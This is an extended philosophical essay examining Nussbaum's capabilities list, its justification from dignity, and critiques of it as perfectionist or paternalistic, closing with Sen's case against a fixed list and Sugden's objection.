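Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability to explain what a government must provide. A baby's untrained capacity to learn a language is a basic capability, and an adult's developed ability to speak is an internal one. A combined capability is an internal capability that a person's circumstances allow her to use. An educated woman living under a repressive regime has the internal capability for political speech but lacks the combined one, because she can't safely speak. In Nussbaum's view the state owes her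 the combined capability, so a legal right isn't enough if she can't use it. Women in many countries have a legal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house.

### From dignity to the list

Nussbaum's argument begins with the idea that a human being is an end and never merely a means to other people's ends. The Stoics held a version of this idea, in which every person, slave or free, has boundless worth, or dignity, because of the capacity for moral reasoning, and no misfortune can damage that dignity. But if dignity is that secure, it is hard to see why it should entitle anyone to food or schooling. The Stoics did not even object to slavery, because they thought a slave's soul was always free.

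Nussbaum agrees that people can't lose their dignity, but she draws on Aristotle and the young Karl Marx to add that human capacities need support from the world to develop. An innocent woman in prison keeps her full worth, but prison harms her by stopping her from using the capacities that give her that worth.

Only some capacities give people a claim on others. People are capable of cruelty, for example, but nobody owes them help in developing it. To identify which ones do, Nussbaum asks people to imagine a life without the chance to develop and use a particular capacity, such as a life with no education. She expects them to conclude that such a life would not be worthy of human dignity.

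Since these judgements could be mistaken, she tests them using Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person compares her general principles with her considered judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until they are consistent. Suppose a man believes that the state should protect everyone from assault, but has never objected to a law that lets husbands rape their wives. Once he notices the conflict, he has to give up either the principle or his tolerance of the law.

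These steps concern what people need for a life worthy of their dignity. To reach a conclusion about governments, Nussbaum also needs the premise that a society's basic institutions should secure the conditions for a minimally decent life. A libertarian could agree with everything she says about dignity and still think feeding people is a task for charity, not government. Nussbaum accepts the premise in her 2008 essay but doesn't defend it there.

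Nussbaum also hopes that citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy will accept the list, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. One of her models is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote that its framers could all agree that human beings are ends, even though only some would explain this by saying that people have souls. Nussbaum claims only that a consensus on her list could develop over time, not that everyone accepts it now.

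Nussbaum says that people's desires helped her arrive at the list and have a "limited ancillary role" in justifying it. If women who have learned to read or left violent husbands would not return to their former lives, their attitude supports the list, but her main argument doesn't depend on it. She relies on informed desires, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people form when others treat them with dignity.

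This restriction weakens the support that desire can give the list. Being treated with dignity is itself on the list, so it is not very surprising if people who have been treated that way want what is on it. Still, women who gained an education and an income of their own might have preferred their old lives, so it counts in Nussbaum's favour if few of them do.

### From Aristotle to a political doctrine

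In essays from the early 1990s, Nussbaum argued differently, defending what she called a "thick vague conception of the good". Like Aristotle, she thought that we have to know what it is for human beings to live well before we can say what a government should do. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, finds two methods in her work for identifying the elements of a good human life. One was to study the myths and stories in which people of many cultures have described themselves. The other was to reflect on what a life must include for us to recognise it as human at all.

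By *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum had adopted much of Rawls's political liberalism, the view that a state whose citizens hold many different faiths shouldn't base its principles on any one doctrine about what life is for. She now presented the list as a political conception that people could accept without agreeing about human nature. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she extended the list to people with severe disabilities and to justice between nations. She thought social contract theories dealt badly with both because they treat justice as a bargain between rough equals.

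She also came to describe the list as only a minimum, covering some necessary conditions for a just society. She doesn't claim that it is a complete political doctrine, still less a complete moral one. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, a reply to the legal scholar Noah Feldman, Nussbaum adds that citizens should be able to accept the argument for the principles as well as the principles themselves. They couldn't if the argument assumed that Aristotle, or the Catholic Church, was right about the good life.

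*Creating Capabilities* (2011) describes two versions of the capability approach, one for comparing the quality of people's lives and another for working out what basic justice requires. Nussbaum places her own theory in the second.

### Room for disagreement

Nussbaum says several features of the list protect pluralism, besides her choice of capability over functioning as the political goal. The list is open to revision, so people from other traditions can argue that she has left something out or included something she shouldn't have. Its items are also abstract, so countries can put them into practice differently. Germany bans some antisemitic speech that the United States protects, and Nussbaum thinks both approaches can be reasonable ways to secure free speech, given the two countries' histories.

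She also avoids basing the list on metaphysical claims, such as claims about the soul. The list protects freedom of speech, association and conscience, so people who dislike their government's policies can say so and organise against them. Finally, she separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She can argue that women everywhere are entitled to vote without thinking that foreign armies would be justified in forcing governments to let them. As Katzer notes, Nussbaum wants the citizens of each state to adopt liberal principles for themselves, although she would let international institutions base their policies on the list.

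Separating justification from enforcement is a good answer to the fear that the list will become an excuse for invasion, but it offers less to a citizen whose own government adopts the list over her objections. The abstract wording helps her only where the items are abstract, and some are quite specific. Nussbaum's list calls for choice in matters of reproduction and for protection from discrimination based on sexual orientation, which many religious traditions reject. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, concludes that Nussbaum is unwilling to let every conception of the good flourish for the sake of toleration or compromise. Vague wording may also only postpone a disagreement. A Catholic and a secular feminist might both vote for "choice in matters of reproduction" and discover their disagreement when a court has to rule on abortion.

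### Is a bill of rights paternalistic?

Nussbaum also answers the charge of paternalism. She points out that any law stops some people from doing what they want, and that a bill of rights does so deliberately. India's constitution overrode many people's preferences when it prohibited caste discrimination, but hardly anyone treats this as an argument against constitutional rights. In her view, people dislike paternalism because they value each person's freedom to choose in important matters, which gives them reason to support laws that guarantee the conditions for that freedom. Nussbaum adds that a government that never questions people's preferences can weaken democracy, because tradition and intimidation can teach people not to want basic liberties.

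The comparison with caste discrimination helps less than it seems to. A law that stops a landlord from turning away lower-caste tenants protects the tenants, so it isn't paternalistic towards the landlord. A woman who doesn't want the vote herself is a harder case. The right to vote hardly restrains her, since she can stay at home on election day. But she may still object that her government has organised public life around an ideal of independent, politically active women that she thinks is wrong. This is an objection to perfectionism, and pointing out that every law restrains somebody doesn't answer it.

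### The objection from perfectionism

Arneson renewed his criticism in 2000. By then he accepted objective goods himself, but he objected that a person's life can go very well even if it entirely lacks some of the items on Nussbaum's list. For example, a composer who lives in the middle of a large city might love her work and her family, and have neither the opportunity nor the wish to spend time with animals or plants. Few people would think her life a poor one because it lacks the eighth capability.

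*Aristotle, Politics, and Human Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2000) responds to Arneson and three other critics. If the list is a political minimum, the composer is not a counterexample, because Nussbaum doesn't have to claim that everyone needs all ten capabilities to live well. The composer might have a splendid life and still be entitled to a public park. But Nussbaum says that each item is necessary for a life worthy of human dignity, and it sounds odd to say that the composer's life falls short of that for lack of a nearby park.

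Nussbaum also does not always keep what people are owed separate from how well their lives go. She applies the same ten capabilities to people with severe cognitive disabilities, partly to emphasise that they are full citizens. In the case of Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay, she sees something tragic in the gap between Sesha's capabilities and those of most human beings. No government caused that gap or could close it, so Nussbaum seems to be judging how Sesha's life is going, not how the state has treated her.

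In *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, Deneulin (2002) argues that policies based on the approach can't avoid promoting a particular conception of the human good. Suppose a government can afford either to build village schools or to subsidise pilgrimages. If it follows Nussbaum's list, it will probably build the schools, and villagers who care more about pilgrimage than about reading may feel that it has favoured another view of the good life over theirs.

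Nussbaum can reply that the government needn't think literate people live better. A villager who can't read a ballot paper or a contract depends on others who can, and the schools would help make her their equal. A similar argument covers political rights and protection from violence and discrimination. The argument is much less convincing for play or contact with nature, which people value mostly because they make life better, so Deneulin seems to be right about those items.

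The problem also affects Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, argues that this account has remained perfectionist even though Nussbaum's work as a whole has moved towards political liberalism. A political liberal can say that the state shouldn't take a female labourer's acceptance of unequal pay as a reason to allow it. Nussbaum makes the further claim that there is something wrong with the preference itself, which a citizen with a different view of a woman's place has no obvious reason to accept.

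### Who decided?

*Reasoning About Well-Being* (Jaggar, 2006) asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jaggar also criticises her for paying too little attention to inequalities of power. The method of testing theories against intuitions raises the question of moral authority. Some people's intuitions are mistaken, and Nussbaum's remedy is to rely on people with varied experience who have tested their intuitions against competing beliefs. Someone has to choose these people, and a philosopher working alone chooses them herself.

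*A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* builds on Jaggar's criticism. It argues that appeals to intuition and to informed desire both fail to meet the standards for a global ethic, and proposes justifying the capabilities through discourse ethics instead. Discourse ethics holds, roughly, that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion.

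Nussbaum says that people from many cultures should be able to agree on a single list of capabilities if they meet in conditions that encourage criticism of tradition and are "free from intimidation and hierarchy". She also presents her list as a proposal that cross-cultural discussion may change. Presenting it this way is a reasonable defence as far as it goes, since anyone may make a proposal and others can judge it on its merits.

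Suppose a village assembly discusses Nussbaum's list and rejects equal property rights for women. Nussbaum can say that the discussion wasn't free, and she may well be right if the wives were afraid to speak in front of their husbands. But if she said this whenever people rejected an item, no discussion could ever count against the list. So she needs a test for free discussion that doesn't depend on what people conclude.

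### Do the arguments support liberal rights?

Katzer asks whether any of Nussbaum's methods can justify the liberal parts of the list, meaning personal liberties, protection from discrimination and democratic rights. He doubts that the study of myths and stories can, because most of the world's literature comes from societies without equal rights. In the Roman historian Livy's story of Menenius Agrippa, for example, society is a body in which each part has its proper place. Friedrich Nietzsche suggested that the best kind of person has mastery over others, and if he was right, not everyone can live well. Nussbaum could pick only the stories that favour equality, but she would then be relying on some other method to choose them.

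Reflecting on what makes a life recognisably human doesn't lead to liberal rights either. A slave in ancient Rome had no political power, but we still recognise him as human. This method would at best justify a threshold of bare survival, which people can reach without liberal rights, as they do under dictatorships.

Katzer thinks an overlapping consensus would also be hard to find. Rawls began from ideas that citizens of a democracy already share, whereas Nussbaum wants a worldwide consensus. More than 160 states had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights when Katzer wrote, but he thought many of them professed support for it without acting on it. Nussbaum could appeal instead to what reasonable people would agree on under good conditions. But even scholars in free discussion disagree about liberal rights, and some defend a group's right to restrict its members'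 freedom of religion.

Katzer thinks the missing element is human dignity. In its modern sense, dignity implies that all human beings have equal moral status, which makes it easy to argue for equal liberties and an equal vote. But Nussbaum has assumed this equality instead of deriving it from an account of what is good for people. Katzer doesn't consider this a mistake, but he concludes that her case for liberal rights rests on the same moral standpoint as other liberal theories, and that thinking about the elements of a good life adds little to it.

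Nussbaum can accept most of this. She says that her political principles have moral content and that universal acceptance of liberal institutions is still a hope. But if Katzer is right, different parts of the list need different defences. Equal dignity gives a strong argument for the vote, even if many people would live just as well without it. The case for play depends much more on the claim that play makes people's lives better, and political liberals try not to make that kind of claim.

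### A political minimum or an account of wellbeing?

Nussbaum can answer many of her critics by limiting the list to what a state owes its citizens. She then doesn't have to say that the composer's life is going badly, or that everyone should admire people who read. But limiting the list this way also leaves her with less of an account of wellbeing.

If Nussbaum treats the list as a purely political doctrine, she has to give up the claim that the woman who can't read and has no wish to learn would have a better life if she could read. She can still say that the woman's government treated her unjustly if nobody ever offered her an education. Arneson had asked why a capability matters to the wellbeing of someone who gives it no weight. Nussbaum can reply that the woman is entitled to an education as a citizen, just as she is entitled to a fair trial even if she never needs one. This is a good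 answer to a question about justice, but it doesn't explain how an education would improve the woman's wellbeing.

A defender of the list could instead answer Arneson's question. Robeyns (2016) argues in *Capabilitarianism*, against Nussbaum, that capability theories of politics don't have to be politically liberal. A defender could therefore present the ten items as an account of how well people's lives go and accept that this makes her a perfectionist. She would then have to explain why the composer is worse off without animals and plants.

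Nussbaum would also find it difficult to give up the question of wellbeing entirely. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes a related project of comparing the quality of life in different countries, and argues that preferences are a bad measure of quality of life for the same reasons that they are a bad basis for a constitution. If she uses literacy rates to show that people live better in one country than in another, she is saying that literacy is part of a good life. The woman who doesn't care about reading can then ask why her illiteracy should count as evidence that she is living badly.

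## Does guaranteeing opportunities instead of outcomes avoid paternalism?

The standard reply to the charge that a list of capabilities is paternalistic is that the state secures each capability and the person decides whether to use it. A government can use literacy rates to judge how well people live and still let a woman decide not to learn to read. On Nussbaum's view, its job is to make sure that she could learn, by providing a school she can reach and afford and by stopping her husband from keeping her at home.

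The reply works well for people who give up one good thing for another. A government can guarantee a celibate monk the opportunity to have sex without objecting to his choice to abstain. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, discusses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would rather have help building a temple than be decently fed. Nussbaum can accept his choice to go hungry for the temple, though she would add that a just society would also enable him to eat.

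Leaving the choice to people may also be better for them. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti relies on a hybrid theory of wellbeing, on which goods benefit people only if they endorse them. She argues that people are more likely to endorse what they do if they were free not to do it. Intropi, in *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom*, gives the example of a flight attendant who exercises because her airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without that rule she would still exercise, perhaps twice a week instead of three times, but wholeheartedly. On a hybrid theory, if the threat spoils her attitude to exercise, exercise does her less good.

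Olsaretti's argument rests on a generalisation about psychology, and she accepts that people can endorse something they had to do. Children who have to practise the piano sometimes come to love it. The argument also doesn't cover everything on Nussbaum's list. Raz, who accepted a similar theory, thought that meeting a person's biological needs benefits her whether or not she endorses it.

### When an opportunity is not enough

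Nussbaum herself makes exceptions to the standard reply. According to Begon, she is sometimes willing to promote functionings directly when they concern health, affiliation, dignity or practical reason. She describes health as "a human good that has value in itself, independent of choice", and uses that value to justify safety rules and laws against drug use. She would also often stop adults from permanently giving up a major capability, such as by selling themselves into slavery, even if nobody has coerced them.

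The philosopher Rutger Claassen argued in 2014 that such exceptions are hard to avoid. As Ingrid Robeyns reports in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, he identified five mechanisms by which protecting capabilities leads a government to promote functionings, and concluded that "any capability theory will have to confront the issue of paternalism". Brune (2018) similarly argues in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* that the idea of a capability makes it hard to separate capabilities from functionings, as Nussbaum tries to do.

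One of Claassen's categories covers people who lack the capacity for voluntary choice. A baby can't decide whether to eat, and a man with advanced dementia may be unable to decide whether to take his medicine. Robeyns says all capability theorists agree that in such cases others should make sure the person is actually nourished and healthy. Some safety rules have a similar justification. Hardly any tenant can judge whether the wiring in her flat is safe, so a government that bans dangerous wiring isn't overriding an informed decision to live with it.

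It is less clear how far this reasoning extends. Robeyns points to evidence that adults often choose badly out of habit or impulse, and thinks a capability theorist could consistently decide either to protect them or to let them make their own mistakes. But if habit alone made a choice involuntary, governments could interfere with almost anything people do.

Claassen calls another category capability training. People have to do some things to become able to do others. A child who has a place at school but never goes will probably grow up unable to read, and then access to libraries won't give her the opportunity to read a novel. Governments therefore make children attend school.

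Capability support concerns functionings that people need in order to keep their other capabilities. A man who never exercises may eventually be unable to climb stairs, and so lose many of his opportunities to work and see his friends. If his government owes him those opportunities throughout his life, it has a reason to get him to exercise, not just to build a gym.

A person's capability can also depend on what other people do. In Robeyns's example, parents may have access to a measles vaccine, but their child is properly protected only if enough other parents vaccinate theirs.

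Some of these cases are more paternalistic than others. A government that requires vaccination to protect other people's children isn't interfering with parents for the parents' own good. Compulsory schooling is for the child's good, but a six-year-old isn't competent to decide whether she will need to read. Robeyns also gives a non-paternalistic reason for requiring some functionings of adults. A state that offers generous welfare benefits may ask recipients to learn to read or to speak the local language, as their part of a fair arrangement. Officials would then have to distinguish people who won't learn from people who can't, which is often difficult.

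Exercise is harder to justify in any of these ways. The man is a competent adult, and the government wants him to exercise mainly for his own benefit.

### How far the exceptions spread

Claassen worries that cases like this may become so common that promoting functionings is no longer an exception. That could happen because most capabilities depend on something else that a person does. The man's ability to work depends on his health, which depends on how he eats, sleeps and drinks. His ability to take part in politics depends on knowing something about it, and he may never read the news. If his government has to secure all his capabilities for life, it has a reason to take an interest in most of his habits.

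How much a government has to encourage people to maintain their capabilities depends partly on how high a theorist sets the threshold for each one. Most people will stay mobile enough to get around the house and reach the shops without any encouragement. But if the government owes them the ability to hike in the mountains at seventy, it will have to start encouraging them much earlier in life.

A longer list of capabilities can also give a government more reasons to interfere. A government that had to secure only nourishment, shelter and basic education would have little reason to care how people spend their free time. Nussbaum's ten capabilities include play and emotional development, which means many more habits could put one of the ten at risk.

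A theorist who guarantees opportunities must still decide how to treat people who lose a capability through their own choices. Suppose a man had every chance to stay fit but didn't take it, and now can't climb stairs. She could say that the government did its duty by giving him that chance and has wronged nobody. The government then has no duty to make him exercise, but it may not owe him a stairlift either. If it does owe him one, taxpayers have a reason of their own to care about his habits. Robeyns adds that it is often impossible to find out why someone made a bad decision, and so whether he is responsible for the result.

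Nussbaum's version seems especially open to the charge of paternalism. Her list is long, and her willingness to stop people from signing away a capability suggests that she doesn't regard its loss as only their own concern. She lets each society set the thresholds, and a society that sets them low will interfere less but also guarantee less.

### Freedom whatever its content

A government that guarantees opportunities without making anyone use them still needs a reason to value them. If an official values the chance to eat well only because people who have it usually eat well, she has no fundamental objection to making them eat well. If she thinks a meal is better for a person who has chosen it, she has a reason not to force anyone, though she still cares mainly about meals. If she values the chance for its own sake, she has to explain why it is worth anything to someone who will never take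 it.

In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), the political philosopher Ian Carter argues that three accounts of the relation between functionings and capabilities are paternalist to different degrees. On the least paternalist account, what matters is that people have certain specific capabilities. But Carter says, in a passage that Begon quotes, that to identify these we still need "a list of independently specified functionings". So someone has decided in advance which activities are important, even if nobody has to take part in them.

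Carter thinks capability theorists seem to move back and forth between these accounts because they want to avoid two mistakes. They emphasise capabilities to avoid paternalism, and functionings to avoid overvaluing opportunities that do nothing for anyone. Nussbaum shares both concerns. She makes capability the goal of politics, but writes that capabilities would be "pointless and idle if they were never used".

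Carter himself proposes a fourth account, on which freedom has value regardless of what it is the freedom to do. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview, Carter (2021) explains that the freedom to do a particular thing may be valuable because that thing is valuable. But if freedom is also valuable as such, it matters how much freedom a person has overall. We can't find that out by adding up how good her options are, because that would measure the value of the options and not the extent of her freedom.

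A government that accepted this account would give people cash where it could. In one of Carter's examples, instead of paying for an operation that would enable someone to move about, it would give him money to spend on whatever capability he preferred. He could spend it on the operation or, like Scanlon's man, on building a temple. No official would have to decide that moving about was more important. Carter argues that only this account would remove all paternalism from the capability approach, and that nothing internal to the approach rules it out.

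Intropi offers a further argument for valuing freedom in this way. Taking away an option, even a bad one, can make someone less likely to endorse the options that are left. Officials will seldom know in advance when this will happen, so they have some reason to protect people's freedom in general. This seems a good reason to be cautious about bans, but a weaker reason to replace operations with cash, because officials can often be fairly confident that someone who can't move about would like to.

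The fourth account gives up the idea that people have a claim to particular capabilities, which Begon thinks is central to the capability approach. A government may owe a patient a choice of several kinds of treatment without owing her the same sum to spend on a Stradivarius. The account is also open to Arneson's complaint about trivial capabilities. If freedom is valuable whatever its content, being able to trek to the South Pole makes Arneson somewhat freer, even though he has no wish to go.

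Carter accepts that some freedoms matter more than others because of what people can do with them. He thinks both kinds of value count. But if a government spends more on mobility than on temples for that reason, it is again relying on a view about which activities are important, and the man who wants the temple can make the same complaint as before.

### Control instead of specified functionings

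Begon wants to keep a list without assuming that any particular functioning belongs in every good life. She proposes that a government should give people control over certain central domains, such as health, sexuality and relationships. The capability for health would then be the power to decide how to treat one's own body, with real help in carrying out the decision, rather than the opportunity to reach somebody else's standard of health or to decline to.

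This makes little difference to people who merely don't value something on Nussbaum's list. Her critic Eric Nelson imagines a misanthrope who sees no value in other people's company. Begon replies on Nussbaum's behalf that the misanthrope can still recognise how much company matters to others, and so agree that it belongs on the list. The problem is more serious for people who can't perform a listed functioning and don't think their lives are worse for it.

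Nussbaum includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction under bodily integrity. Asexual people feel no sexual desire, and Begon argues that at least some of them are incapable of sexual satisfaction. If so, no government can give them a real opportunity for it while they remain asexual. A government might one day offer a treatment, and some people might want it. But Begon finds it insulting to justify the offer by claiming that nobody can live a life worthy of human dignity without this opportunity. An asexual woman can, however, have control over her sexual life, and she has good reason to want it, since it includes being free to refuse a sexual relationship. A government might support her by teaching people that asexuality is a sexual orientation and not an illness.

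Nussbaum could reply that she asks the state to provide only the social conditions of health, and that the state could treat sexuality the same way, by removing bad laws and preventing violence. An asexual person would benefit from that as much as anyone. This reply brings Nussbaum's policies close to Begon's, but it doesn't remove the insult if Nussbaum still says that every dignified life includes the opportunity for sexual satisfaction. To remove it, she would have to say instead that this opportunity is important to many people.

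Begon makes the same point about religion. A government could tell an atheist that it protects religious expression because no dignified life is complete without the opportunity for it. Or it could say that religion is part of some reasonable people's idea of a good life. The law might be the same in both cases, but only the first explanation ranks a religious activity above the atheist's way of living.

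For deaf people, the amendment could also change what the government pays for. If hearing is the functioning that matters, the obvious policy is to offer cochlear implants, which give many deaf people some access to sound. Begon would offer implants as one option alongside sign-language interpreters, visible traffic signals and schools that teach in a suitable language. Someone content to be deaf would then get help to live well as a deaf person.

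This is the best case for Begon's view, but it also shows how much the idea of control leaves undecided. Implants usually help children born deaf most if surgeons fit them early, before the children can choose. Whoever chooses for them needs a view about how much hearing would contribute to their lives. A town with a small budget may also have to choose between more implants and more interpreters, and it can't do so just by saying that people should control their own sensory experience.

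Begon concedes that we can identify the important domains only by considering the valuable functionings that people might pursue in them. Control over sexual expression, for example, matters because of the value of what people might do with it. But no single functioning has to be essential, and people with unusual needs can help decide what each domain includes, which is an improvement on a list of required opportunities. Still, someone has to decide that sexuality is a central domain and, say, aggression is not. Begon doubts that people would agree to include aggression for its own sake, though a man who enjoys fighting might get tax breaks for his martial arts club under the heading of play.

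The proposal also assumes that autonomy is valuable. Begon doesn't defend this to people who aren't liberals, because the aim is to improve Nussbaum's liberal theory from within. A woman who believes her husband should make her decisions can use her control to let him do so, but she may still object to a government that makes individual control its goal.

People who do value control may think Begon gives them too much of it. On this view, the state should not stop a competent adult from choosing genital cutting or the amputation of a healthy limb. Begon considers these consequences an advantage. Supporters of Nussbaum's restrictions will probably conclude that health matters apart from a person's control over it.

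### Looking at what people achieve

A separate objection is that control isn't the only thing that makes people's lives better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that people get many benefits without doing anything. Babies are nourished because adults feed them, and everyone in a town benefits when malaria disappears. Cohen thought capability theorists had produced an "athletic" account of wellbeing, on which people benefit only from what they achieve for themselves.

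Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, replies to Cohen that giving people control can be the goal of public policy even if wellbeing doesn't consist in having control. People can benefit passively from the end of malaria, and a government can still have a duty to give them a say in what it does for them. This is a good reply, but it means that Begon, like Nussbaum when she treats her list as purely political, no longer tries to explain how a capability improves the life of someone who doesn't value it.

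Begon has a stricter standard for control than Sen does. Sen thought that a disabled woman has the capability to go out if volunteers always help her, just as she would if she had servants who had to obey her. Begon replies that the woman isn't in control if she depends on the volunteers' goodwill, because they might stop coming. A government that accepted this argument would give her a right to assistance, so concern for people's freedom can lead to more public support.

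Concern for freedom doesn't require a government to ignore outcomes. Capability theorists often say their approach uses at least as much information as one based on functionings, and adds information about freedom. Marc Fleurbaey's *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006) questions this claim. If we know only what options a person has, we don't know which one she took. Suppose two sisters have the same money, the same shops and the same freedom to eat, but one of them is badly undernourished. A government that looked only at their opportunities would see no difference between them.

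Fleurbaey argues for looking at refined functionings, Sen's term, which here means a person's functionings together with her capabilities. An official would then know that the undernourished sister could eat but isn't eating, which gives him a reason to ask why. She might be fasting, or too depressed to cook.

Achievements are also often easier to observe. A nurse can weigh a woman, but has to guess what other lives were open to her. Robeyns argues that we should treat differences between groups in what people achieve as evidence of unequal capabilities, unless we have a plausible reason to think the groups would choose differently. If the women in a village are much thinner than the men, it would be odd to start by assuming that the women prefer to eat less.

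People's opportunities can also conflict. Two parents of a small child may each be free to take a demanding job as long as the other doesn't. If we listed their options separately, they might look equally free, even if the mother always stays at home. If we also know what each parent does, we at least have a reason to ask how they decided.

Finding out how someone is living isn't paternalistic in itself, because it doesn't interfere with her. If the undernourished sister has chosen to fast and objects when the official records her as worse off, her complaint is about perfectionism.

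### The part of the charge that survives

Guaranteeing opportunities instead of outcomes meets much of the objection that a capabilities list forces competent adults to live in an approved way. The objection still applies when someone's own informed choices threaten a capability that the government has committed to securing for her. Low thresholds and a short list would make such conflicts less common. A theorist can also let people bear the consequences of their choices, but must then accept that some people will fall below the threshold.

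Suppose a man understands that he will probably be housebound at seventy unless he starts walking regularly, and would still rather watch television. If his government has promised him only the chance to stay mobile, it can build a park and leave him alone. If it has promised that he will be mobile at seventy, it may have to choose between keeping its promise and respecting his decision.

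## Can Sen do without a list?

Under Nussbaum's list, a woman who can't read has a claim on her government, but she can still ask why a philosopher's list should be the measure of her life. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, also opposed a fixed list, calling it a mistake to build a "mausoleum" for one that would serve every purpose and never change as people's understanding improved. He would leave the choice and weighting of capabilities to public discussion in each setting.

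### Why Sen refuses a fixed list

Sen does not object to lists as such. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, recalls helping the economist Mahbub ul Haq design the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries by income, life expectancy and education. They needed a very short list that the available statistics could cover. Sen also calls Nussbaum's list extremely useful for setting out minimal rights against deprivation. But a list that suits one purpose may work badly for another, and permanently leaving a capability off the list gives it zero weight in every future comparison.

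Circumstances also change. In 1947, newly independent India could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen thinks that access to the internet has become important to all Indians since it arrived. People can also learn from argument when their circumstances stay the same. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedoms that others had barely noticed, such as freedom from a fixed family role.

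Nussbaum can accept much of this, since she is open to revising her list and Sen objects to a list that theorists choose "without any general social discussion or public reasoning". They disagree more clearly about priorities. Nussbaum thinks everyone is entitled to a threshold level of all ten capabilities, whereas Sen thinks their relative importance depends on the situation. Food may come first when people have homes but are starving, and shelter when they are well fed but exposed to the weather. He also rejects any strict ranking in which the smallest gain in nourishment would outweigh the largest loss of shelter.

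People who discuss such priorities will seldom agree on exact weights, but Sen thinks they can often rank options without them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people who value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four would choose one unit of literacy and two of health over two of literacy and one of health. But if a policy added three units of literacy and took away one unit of health, the first person would support it, the second would be indifferent and the other two would object. Sen would leave the outcomes with and without the policy unranked. This accurately reflects the disagreement, but it doesn't help a minister who has to approve or reject the policy.

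### Agency and freedom

Sen distinguishes wellbeing from agency, and achievement from freedom. These distinctions set his view apart from preference satisfaction, even though he relies on what people themselves conclude through public discussion.

A person's agency goals are all the things she has reason to value, including things that don't make her own life better. Vallentyne, in *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*, gives as examples a loved one's wellbeing and the health of the environment. When Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule in India, he harmed his own nourishment for an aim he cared about more. A theory on which getting anything he wanted was good for him would leave out that harm. Sen can count the fast as a success for Gandhi's agency and a loss to at least one part of his wellbeing. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, adds that concern for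 agency means judging policies by whether they help people act for themselves, as well as by the good or bad things that happen to them.

Some preference theorists can make the same distinction. Arneson counted only what a person wants for her own sake, and Heathwood only what genuinely attracts her, so neither has to say that the fast was good for Gandhi.

The distinction between achievement and freedom, which separates fasting from starving, also applies to preferences. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, explains why getting what one wants is not enough for freedom. Suppose a prisoner trains himself to want to stay in prison. He now gets what he prefers, but the guards would keep him there even if he wanted to leave. To be free, he would have to get what he preferred whether he wanted to stay or leave. Standard consumer theory overlooks this requirement, because it implies that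 people lose nothing if someone removes every option except the one they would have picked.

On this view, a person doesn't always have to make the choice herself. If doctors follow an unconscious patient's known wish to refuse a treatment, they respect her freedom, because her preference still determines what they do.

Sen also separates the opportunities people have from the way others treat them. In his example, Natasha wants to go out for the evening. If the authorities order her out of the house, she does what she would have chosen anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. If they make her stay in and polish other people's shoes, they also take away an opportunity she values. A preference theorist can reply that Natasha would rather go out without being ordered to, so she hasn't got everything she wants. The contented prisoner is a harder case, since he may have no unsatisfied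 wishes.

But Arneson also cared about opportunities, and had asked Sen what makes an opportunity valuable to someone who gives it no weight. Sen's answer depends on his repeated description of a capability as an opportunity to live in a way that people "have reason to value".

### What people have reason to value

*Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson 2016) interprets Sen's phrase "reason to value" to mean that a person values something, can give a reason for it, and still endorses it after reflection. This reflection needs help from other people, because everyone sees the world from a limited position. Sen compares this to seeing the sun and moon from the earth, where they look the same size and someone who doesn't know how far away they are may conclude that they really are. Similarly, a woman in a society that bans education for girls may dismiss schooling because she has never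 seen what it does for women elsewhere.

Sen therefore wants discussion to cross borders. He follows Adam Smith, who thought people can judge their own sentiments only by viewing them from a certain distance. Sen thinks outsiders might have something useful to say about the stoning of women in Afghanistan under the Taliban and executions in the United States. A claim about which capabilities matter has to survive open and informed discussion, so its popularity under a government that suppresses debate is not much evidence for it.

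On Jansson's reading, Sen's view is close to the theories that count a person's idealised preferences or her considered values, except that conversation partly replaces private deliberation. But "reason to value" can also mean that something is worth valuing whether or not the person ever comes to see it. Suppose a woman has heard all the arguments for literacy and still gives it no weight. On Jansson's reading, she has no reason to value being able to read. She might have one in the other sense, but then Sen would have to explain to Arneson what makes reading valuable. Public discussion adds a further complication, because the other participants may all decide that she has reason to value literacy.

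### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden objected to this in 2006, when he compared Sen with Mill. As Sugden reads him, Mill thought people were better off for being free to act on whatever desires they had, within limits set by a fair starting point. Sen instead values their freedom to choose what they have reason to desire, and looks to democracy for a collective judgement about what that is. Sugden worried that a society, or its theorists, would then decide what was best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly.

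Suppose a town concludes, after a thoughtful debate, that nobody has reason to value playing video games all day. If it then closes the arcade, it takes away nothing that counts as a valuable opportunity, even from a man who spends every afternoon there. In *Libertarian paternalism and the capability approach. Friends or foes?*, Ostapiuk cites Sugden among many critics who think both Sen's approach and the nudge movement invite paternalism.

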